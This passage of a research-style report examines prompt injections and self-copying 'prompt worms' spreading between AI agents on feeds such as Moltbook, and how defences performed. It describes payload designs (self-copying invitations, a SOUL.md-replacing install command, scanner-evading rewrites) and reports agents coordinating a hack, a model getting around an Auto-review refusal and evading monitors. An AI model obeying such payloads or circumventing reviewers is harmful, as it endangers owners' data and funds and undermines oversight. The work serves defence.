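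This is the clearest public example of an injection crossing from one agent to another through a social feed. It was not a worm, because the order didn't include an instruction to copy it, and Bankrbot paid without passing it on. The setup also favoured the attacker unusually strongly, because Bankrbot's job was to obey posts from the accounts linked to its wallets, whereas an agent on Moltbook is only supposed to read other agents' posts. An earlier version of Bankr's agent ignored replies from Grok to prevent such attacks, but the developers dropped that safeguard when they rewrote the software.

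Bankr later suffered a second theft, in which 14 wallets lost about $150,000. Yellow's *Bankr Halts Trading After 14 Wallets Lose $150K To AI Attack* quotes the founder of the security firm SlowMist, who blamed social engineering that exploited the trust between automated agents. But Bankr also warned victims that the attacker might have their wallets' seed phrases. Tricking an agent into a transfer wouldn't normally reveal those, so the cause is less clear than in Grok's case.

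A larger loss, in February, was probably a mistake by the agent rather than a prompt injection. A trading agent called Lobstar Wilde sent its entire holding of about 52 million tokens, which its operator valued at about $450,000, to a stranger who had asked on social media for about $320. OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026) classifies the transfer as an error. The stranger asked openly, and no disguised instruction told the agent to give away everything. An agent that can make this mistake in response to an ordinary post is a risk to its owner even if it recognises every injection.

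### Searching for copies

To look for spread on Moltbook, Papadopoulos and colleagues searched an archive of posts up to 18 March 2026. They narrowed it down in stages:

| Stage | Posts left |
|---|---|
| Full archive | 1.4 million |
| After removing posts that mentioned mbc-20, a heavily spammed token | 0.7 million |
| After a keyword search | about 35,000 |
| After Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged which were real attempts to spread something | about 2,000, by about 400 authors |

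The keywords covered requests to repost a text, instructions to change SOUL.md or other directives, and common injection phrases. The final 2,000 posts are about 0.3% of those that remained after removing the token spam. This share is much lower than most estimates of malicious posts on the site because the researchers wanted only posts whose authors were trying to make something spread.

They then looked for related posts in three ways. They searched for distinctive markers, such as a link or an unusual name, which might remain if an agent rewrote the rest. They looked for shared runs of ten words, which would reveal partial copies. They also compared the posts by meaning, which could identify a paraphrase with no wording in common.

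All three methods found essentially the same clusters of posts. In nearly every cluster, one account or a small group had written most of the posts, although the clusters looked like successful outbreaks at first. When those accounts stopped posting, new posts soon stopped too. Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that there was probably no successful mind virus on Moltbook, despite several attempts.

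The share of a cluster's posts written by accounts other than those that started it gives a rough upper limit on how well its payload was spreading. Suppose the accounts that started a cluster wrote 900 of its 1,000 posts. Even if the other 100 were all written by agents obeying an earlier copy, each copy led to an average of only 100 ÷ 1,000 = 0.1 new ones, far below the 1 needed to sustain the spread.

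### The invitation to m/askmoltys

The most prominent cluster advertised a submolt called m/askmoltys. The author asked agents to post there about daily life with their owners, and to add the full invitation to the end of everything they posted in future. The author also asked them to save this rule in memory. The text included detailed instructions for posting, following and upvoting through the site's API.

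The invitation therefore had the main parts of a prompt worm: a simple task, a request to save the instructions, and a request to copy them exactly. Agents could also write their own post above the copied block, which allowed for the variety that a forum encourages. That might have helped the invitation avoid the dilution that stopped payloads on the Clawstagram replica.

Some accounts outside the main group reposted the invitation. This suggests that at least a few agents obeyed a self-copying injection on a public forum, although their owners could also have told them to take part. The invitation's request was undisguised, so although crude injections failed in Zenity Labs' tests, they evidently work on some agents on the site.

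Seven accounts wrote most of the posts. They posted at equal rates and at nearly the same times, which suggests that one person controlled them all. When they stopped, activity in the submolt quickly died down. Papadopoulos and colleagues found no sign that agents that received the injection passed it on to other agents.

The timing can't entirely rule out a second hop. An agent that reposted the invitation while the seven accounts were active could have copied it from them or from another agent, and the archive doesn't show which post it had read. A few copies from other agents could be hidden among the posts from the main group, but if such copying had been common, the reposting should have lasted longer after the seven accounts stopped.

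### The church of the lobster

The one partial exception was Crustafarianism, a religion for agents that Papadopoulos and colleagues label church.molt. Its posts urged agents to spread its message to other places they could reach, such as Discord servers, Slack workspaces and their owners' social networks. The posts also included an installation command that replaced an agent's SOUL.md and memory with versions containing the church's teachings.

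This resembles the hybrid attack on Clawstagram, where a script did the copying. But fewer than ten of the posts with the installation command came from agents other than the main poster. The researchers suspect that the replacement files weren't designed to make agents spread the command, or didn't work as intended.

As in the m/askmoltys case, one agent wrote most of the posts about the church, but other agents contributed more this time and stayed active for a little while after the main poster slowed down. People may have driven some of this activity, since the church was also popular with people online and an owner who liked the joke could have told an agent to join.

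An apparent conversion can be misleading. Tenable's researcher was invited to a church, apparently the same one, and the researcher's account joined. A person was controlling the account, but to anyone studying the archive it would look like an agent that had accepted the message.

### What the search could have missed

The search is good evidence against a large outbreak of openly self-copying posts before mid-March. It would have been much less likely to detect a chain of three or four agents, and most payloads with a reproduction number below 1 spread no further than that.

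The search also began with explicit keywords, so it could have missed a disguised request to copy, like the one in OpenAI's email example. Comparing posts by meaning wouldn't necessarily have caught such a request, because the researchers compared other posts only with the 2,000 they had already identified. Removing every post that mentioned mbc-20 could also have removed injections hidden in that spam.

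The search would have missed a payload that spread through private messages, or through posts that users or the site deleted before anyone recorded them, because the archive contains neither. An owner has to approve a private conversation before it starts, which should slow a payload, but agents that have permission to talk may trust one another more. The search also left out comments, and De Marzo, Marin and Garcia counted nearly five of them for every post on the site. An infected agent could have pasted a payload under popular threads without writing a post.

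An agent can also save a payload in its files and never post it, or take it to another platform, as the church asked its followers to do. In both cases, owners' machines would be compromised, but the forum would show no sign of it.

The archive ends too early to cover most of Moltbook's first year. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia's larger collection doesn't fill the gap, because they studied patterns of activity and popularity, not injections. A payload that failed on agents in February might be more or less effective on the models that owners have connected since.

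In later incidents elsewhere, agents influenced one another through shared boards without an outside attacker. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined a case in which OpenAI's agents used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate a hack of the AI company Hugging Face. According to Willison, about 1,200 agents communicated there, and 700 of them took part in the attack. These figures don't give a reproduction number, because they don't show how many of the 700 joined because of another agent's post.

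## Defences and how they did in tests

A payload spreads through a feed only if an agent reads it, obeys it, acts on it, saves it and reposts it. A defence can interrupt any of these steps, and how reliable it has to be depends on what it protects. In the earlier example, a post with 200 readers had a reproduction number of 1.6. A defence that stopped half of the infections would cut that to 0.8, and the outbreak would die out. The same defence would protect a wallet poorly, because half of the attempted thefts would still succeed.

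### Filtering what agents read

A filter, sometimes called an AI firewall, can check each post before it enters the agent's context window. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes such filters as widely recommended but usually unable to catch fully developed attacks. In one example from 2025, an email about a company restructuring listed ordinary action items but also asked for an employee's name and address to be sent to a "compliance" system. The attack worked in half of OpenAI's tests when the user asked ChatGPT to research the day's emails. OpenAI compares detecting such an attack to spotting a lie without the necessary context, since a filter would have to know that the company had no such system.

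Attackers can also rewrite a payload until it passes a scanner. The skill scanner in Hermes Agent has more than 65 rules and stopped AgentWorm's original payloads. The researchers then changed how the packages carried out the same actions, and *AgentWorm* reports that the scanner flagged none of the new versions. The scanner never caught the instruction to pass the payload on, which was written in ordinary English.

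A simple filter would still have caught some of what people posted on Moltbook, such as Hackerclaw's near-identical requests for upvotes.

### A warning that worked and rules that mostly didn't

Papadopoulos and colleagues tested a much simpler defence, a single paragraph added to the end of OpenClaw's default SOUL.md. It warned the agent that many others had caught "mind viruses", or self-spreading thoughts or goals, and told it to refuse any request to do something and pass it on to the next agent. The researchers used the first version they generated, without tuning.

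The warning paragraph almost completely stopped the action payloads, which had been infecting about half of their targets. In many cases, the warned agent also persuaded the infected one to clean up its SOUL.md. One cured agent left itself a note to assume that its own files could be compromised.

Those payloads had evolved against agents without the warning, so the researchers repeated the search against Claude Haiku 4.5 agents that had it. They tested more than 150 payloads over 15 generations. The model that rewrote the payloads could read the full transcripts, which showed the defence it had to get past. No payload spread beyond one hop, and most didn't infect even one agent. In a few cases, the warned agent carried out the requested action but refused to pass the payload on, so the warning gives less protection against harm than against spread.

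The warning may also miss some attacks. In these harder searches, including one against Claude Sonnet 4.6, one version of the cryptocurrency advert infected the next agent about 5% of the time. It presented the file and the changes to SOUL.md as a helpful tip about surviving memory wipes, with no order to copy a text. Papadopoulos and colleagues didn't find a version that kept spreading, but a steady 5% would be enough to sustain the spread if each infected agent met more than 20 others. They also acknowledge that a jailbreak might make an agent ignore the warning. They still think the defender has the advantage, because small changes to the warning would probably defeat a payload designed to get around it.

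Written rules did much worse against AgentWorm, which gets an agent to add the payload to its own AGENTS.md. The researchers took security rules that OpenClaw users had already published and tested three sets, each of which added to the one before:

| Rules in the agent's files | Web page | Skill package | Direct message | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54% | 81% | 59% | 65% |
| General caution, such as asking before acting externally | 45% | 65% | 55% | 55% |
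| Also: treat outside text as data, never as instructions | 45% | 75% | 40% | 53% |
| Also: never edit your own files because a message, page or skill asks | 25% | 50% | 35% | 37% |

Each set of rules had 180 trials across four models, 60 for each route. That is too few to distinguish 55% from 53%, and the rise from 65% to 75% for skill packages could also be chance. Telling agents to treat outside text as data, which the researchers call current best practice, had no measurable benefit beyond general caution. The drop to 37% is too large to be chance, but the attack still succeeded in more than a third of trials against a rule that described it almost exactly.

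According to *AgentWorm*, the main problem was that the model read the rule and the payload in the same file, gave them equal authority, and followed the one with more concrete steps. This explains why agents obeyed the payload after saving it, but not why an agent with a rule against such edits saved it.

Several differences between the studies could explain why one warning worked so much better than the other rules. Papadopoulos and colleagues ran their search against the warning on Claude Haiku 4.5, while the AgentWorm team used MiniMax-M2.5, DeepSeek-V3.2, GLM-5 and Kimi-K2.5. In the direct-message chain, the payload arrived in a conversation, with an open request that the agent spread it. AgentWorm's payload could arrive as part of a skill's setup, and the infected agent had up to three attempts to get the target to accept it. Once in AGENTS.md, that payload had the same status as the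 rules, whereas the warned Haiku agents usually refused before saving anything.

The wording may matter too. None of AgentWorm's rules mentioned self-spreading messages, although its payload contained an explicit instruction to spread it. Testing the "mind virus" paragraph against AgentWorm would show how much of the gap comes from the wording.

A warning could also interfere with legitimate work, because agents in a company often need to pass on instructions. In earlier simulations of cooperating agents, defences that reduced spread tended to make the agents worse at collaborating.

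### Training models to resist

Developers can build resistance into the model itself, so that it doesn't depend on owners adding a warning. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes training an automated attacker, GPT-Red, alongside a group of defending models. In each exercise, GPT-Red controlled something a defender would read, such as part of a file, an email or a banner on a web page. GPT-Red earned a reward when its attack worked, and the defender earned one for resisting the attack and completing the user's task. If the defender didn't have to complete the task, it could do well by refusing everything. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find new attacks, which OpenAI then used to train GPT-5.6.

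GPT-Red successfully attacked GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios in a replica of an earlier injection contest, compared with 13% for human testers. After practising on a simulation, it also attacked an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth over $100 and offer that for 50 cents too, and cancel another customer's order.

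Prompt injections carried by a feed are indirect. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives GPT-5.6 Sol a failure rate of 3.77% on indirect injections, about 75 times the 0.05% that OpenAI reported for GPT-Red's direct injections.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows large improvements in the model that the company released in September:

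| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect injections in OpenAI's GPT-Red tests that succeeded | 3.77% | 0.21% |
| Gray Swan benchmark: at least one success in 15 attempts | 27.0% | 8.5% |
| Simulated message board: agent followed improper instructions | 52% | 0% |

If every successful injection led to one intact repost, a payload with a 3.77% success rate would need about 27 readers per post to keep spreading. At 0.21%, it would need about 476. But these rates are averages over many attacks, and a real attacker would use the best one available. An attack that works on one Astra agent may well work on many others, since they run on the same model.

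The security company Gray Swan's benchmark is a useful check because OpenAI didn't write the attacks. It uses 1,810 injections from contests held in early 2026, with aims such as stealing data and making unauthorised payments. The 8.5% figure shows that persistence still helps the attacker.

The message-board test most resembles Moltbook. OpenAI gave the agent a browsing task but no internet connection, and left a simulated message board for it to find. Posts on the board encouraged it to disclose private information, promise favours or approve improper access. Nearly every agent found the board. GPT-5.6 Sol engaged with it in 84% of runs and Astra in 27%.

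GPT-5.6 Sol followed the instructions in 52% of the message-board runs, although it had resisted more than 96% of the indirect injections in the GPT-Red tests. OpenAI had repeatedly revised the message-board test to provoke this behaviour, so the 52% is not an estimate of how often it would happen on a real forum. But the difference suggests that a model can be good at resisting ordinary injections and still trust other agents too much. OpenAI also cautions that Astra's lack of failures in such tests doesn't show that it would be reliable elsewhere.

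In tests of Anthropic's models, resistance to prompt injection depended heavily on safeguards outside the model. VentureBeat reports that attacks hijacked a browser agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 in 31.5% of attempts without safeguards, but only 0.5% with them. An owner who connects the same model to OpenClaw won't necessarily get those safeguards. Anthropic says its Mythos 5 model achieved the best result yet on an external injection benchmark by Gray Swan.

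### Six thousand failed emails

Irarrázaval (2026) challenged people to extract a secret from an AI agent by email, which tested both the training of Claude Opus 4.6 and about 15 lines of written rules. *What happens when you put an AI agent's email on Hacker News* reports that 1,600 senders made 4,000 attempts in the first three days. Some claimed to be the agent's administrator or invented an emergency, and others wrote in French, Spanish or Italian. Fake support tickets and similar requests came closer to succeeding than crude attacks, but they also failed.

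In *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant*, Willison (2026) took the failure of 6,000 attack emails as a sign that the labs' training was making attacks much harder. If the emails had been independent tests of the same agent, the success rate for such emails would very probably be below 0.05%.

But a few hundred attacks into the challenge, the agent began to skip emails that looked like injections, and Irarrázaval had to restart it several times. Around the 500th email, it wrote in its memory that it was probably the target of a coordinated security exercise. An agent on Moltbook has less evidence that it is under attack, because most of the posts it reads are harmless.

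Most senders also made a single attempt instead of building up a conversation. Irarrázaval considers someone who patiently exchanges 20 emails more dangerous than someone who sends 20 variations at once. An attacker on a feed can practise in private, as Zenity Labs did when it tested draft posts on its own agents. The finished post then reaches many agents, so it can do damage even if it works on only a few of them.

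Irarrázaval suspects the attacks failed mainly because of the choice of model, and would like to see weaker ones tested. But even Opus 4.6 did much worse when it operated a graphical interface. VentureBeat reports that a single attempt there succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, attackers had succeeded in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them. In a restricted coding environment, the model resisted all 200 attempts.

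Some scenarios must have been easy to attack while others withstood every attempt. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, almost all the targets would have been compromised long before the 200th attempt. An agent's success at protecting one secret in an inbox is therefore weak evidence of how it would handle a different task on a forum.

### Blocking commands or isolating the agent

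Some controls work even if the model follows the injected instructions. The AgentWorm team tested two of OpenClaw's own controls on the same four models. The first restricted shell commands, either allowing only six that read information or disabling them all. The second ran the agent's tools in a sandbox.

| Control | Saved the payload | Ran it | Passed it on | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | 71% | 76% | 65% |
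| Commands restricted | 75% | 0% | 70% | 0% |
| Sandbox | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Restricting commands reduced the official success rate to zero only because an attack had to complete all three steps to count as successful. Agents still edited AGENTS.md with a file tool that the restriction didn't affect, and they passed the payload on in ordinary messages.

The restriction may not stop the harm from every payload either. In the defence test, it blocked the payload that fetched the attacker's orders because that payload used a shell command. But *AgentWorm* elsewhere describes the same payload as using OpenClaw's web-fetching tool, which would work without shell commands, and an attacker would presumably choose that version.

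The sandbox stopped the attack by making file changes temporary. The agent could still edit AGENTS.md, but only inside an isolated container that disappeared at the end of the session. At the next start, OpenClaw loaded the original file. This protection doesn't depend on the model recognising the attack, so it should also work for weaker models.

An agent could still repost a payload during the session in which it read the payload, because the text would be in its context window and it could publish a post without editing a file. The AgentWorm tests checked for spread in a new channel, so their result of zero spread doesn't cover this case. A sandboxed agent can also still misuse an email account or wallet that it has access to.

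Isolation is hard to combine with memory, because OpenClaw agents keep their memory in ordinary files. If the sandbox discards every change, the agent forgets what it learned, but a payload can also use any files the owner lets persist. Deng and colleagues add that researchers have found ways out of OpenClaw's sandbox, and that a sandbox can't repair memory an attacker has already poisoned.

### What owners switch on

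In April 2026, the AgentWorm team collected every OpenClaw settings file it could find on GitHub. It had 82 after removing duplicates and unreadable files. None turned on the sandbox, and only three restricted commands. Fifty-one required authentication, which controls who can connect to the agent but doesn't stop a prompt worm, because the agent reads the payload during a session its owner has already authorised.

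These files aren't a random sample of OpenClaw users. Many were templates, and owners who keep their settings private may be more careful. The 36 files that owners had backed up from their own agents are probably more representative. None of these restricted commands or used a sandbox, though 29 required authentication, so many of the owners had given security some thought. Even if the 36 backups were a random sample, finding no sandboxes among them would be consistent with up to about 10% of owners using one.

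Written rules were also often missing. Of 393 SOUL.md templates in two popular collections, 55% contained no security instructions. *AgentWorm* gives slightly inconsistent counts of templates that tell the agent to protect its own configuration files, reporting none in one place and fewer than five in another.

Inconvenience seems to be part of the reason. The researchers found 14 reports of problems with OpenClaw's system for approving commands. In one, choosing "Always Allow" for a harmless command also approved the shell program, which can run any other command. One user spent 20 to 30 minutes a day on approvals and went back to an older version. The researchers recommend turning the sandbox on by default, so that owners would have to make an effort to remove it.

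### Separate permissions and owner approval

Owners can secure the most sensitive files without isolating everything by making those files read-only to the agent. The agent could still load AGENTS.md and SOUL.md at each start, but only its owner could edit them. This would protect the file from which payloads spread best in the direct-message experiments. However, the agent could no longer adjust its own instructions, and MEMORY.md would have to stay writable for it to learn anything.

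For files like that, Deng and colleagues suggest checking each new entry for contradictions, policy violations and hidden instructions before saving it. They also suggest keeping regular snapshots so that the owner can restore an earlier version. They don't test either measure. The check would probably miss planted opinions like those in the Moltbook-style simulation, which contained no instructions. Restoring a snapshot doesn't require recognising the payload, but the owner has to notice that something is wrong, and loses whatever the agent has learned since the last clean copy.

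The same separation can apply to the feed. An agent that reads Moltbook but can't post anywhere has no direct way to pass on a payload. An owner could also have a second agent, without access to private data or powerful tools, read the feed and summarise it for the main agent. The summary might still contain an injection, though experiments on retelling suggest that the injection would often be weaker. Either arrangement makes the agent less useful as a member of the forum.

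Owner approval makes most sense for actions that are rare or hard to undo, such as payments and edits to AGENTS.md. Few owners should need to edit that file every day. If the agent reads the feed at night, the action has to wait until morning. Owners also need to know who suggested the action, since an edit that adds a routine setup step looks harmless if the approval request omits that it came from a stranger. Deng and colleagues recommend showing the reviewer where the request came from.

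OpenAI tested a policy that specifies when the model must ask the user for approval. The tests used realistic workplace tasks with ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions, so they covered general mistakes as well as injections.

| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised transactions | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
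| Data leaks | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |

The policy greatly reduced unauthorised payments by GPT-5.6 Sol. It helped Astra less and made little difference to Astra's data leaks. A payment limit enforced by software is safer than a policy alone, because under a policy the model still has to recognise that it should ask.

OpenAI says ChatGPT guards against some data leaks with a system called Safe Url, which detects when the assistant is about to send information from the conversation to a third party. The system then either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transfer. Users get fewer requests because the system steps in only in these cases. It would be harder to use on Moltbook, where an agent sends information to strangers every time it posts.

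A second model can review an agent's actions when the owner isn't available. Auto-review, a feature of OpenAI's Codex, checks certain commands before they run outside the sandbox. In a test that began just after Auto-review refused an action, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the refusal in 5% of runs at its highest reasoning setting, while Astra never did. The test measured whether the models accepted a refusal, so it doesn't show how often the reviewer would approve a harmful action by mistake.

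### What the forum's operator can do

Moltbook's known measures mainly target human intruders and bulk posting. They include a puzzle for posters, posting limits for new accounts, suspensions for repeated posts and an intervention against mass commenting.

These measures make flooding harder but would do less to stop a worm. Infected agents have genuine accounts, and one that posts a single copy stays well within the posting limits. Checking for repetition only within each account would miss a thousand agents posting the same text once each. Comparing posts across accounts would reveal this and force an attacker to vary the wording, which tends to weaken a payload.

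An operator could also screen new posts the way Papadopoulos and colleagues searched Moltbook's archive, first with keywords and then with a language model. Over the roughly seven weeks the archive covers, the model would have judged about 700 posts a day and a person would have reviewed about 40. To catch requests that avoid the keywords, the operator could flag any unusual passage or link that suddenly appears from many unrelated accounts, without working out its purpose.

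An operator should also be able to record which agents fetched a post and what they published afterwards. It could use those records to test whether reading a payload made agents more likely to repost it, and to estimate the reproduction number, which outside researchers can't measure.

A site could limit how many agents see a suspicious post until someone checks it. If it showed each unchecked copy to at most 100 agents, the payload in the earlier example would die out. Legitimate posts would also take longer to reach a large audience, and the limit would have to cover comments, since an infected agent could otherwise post the payload in a popular thread.

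Companies that run the models can see some activity that a forum's operators can't. OpenAI monitors all of Astra's tool use in external deployment for misaligned behaviour, which could reveal an agent leaking files without posting about it. But OpenAI found that Astra could sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors when instructed to carry out sabotage. A provider can also monitor only its own models, while a worm could also infect agents that run open models on their owners' machines.

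Deleting a payload doesn't help agents that have already saved it, but the operator could try to reach them by adding a notice to the instruction file they fetch when they visit the site. The operator could ask them to look for the payload or alert their owners. But owners should want to prevent their agents from editing SOUL.md on Moltbook's instructions, so it would be safer to ask the owners to make the change.
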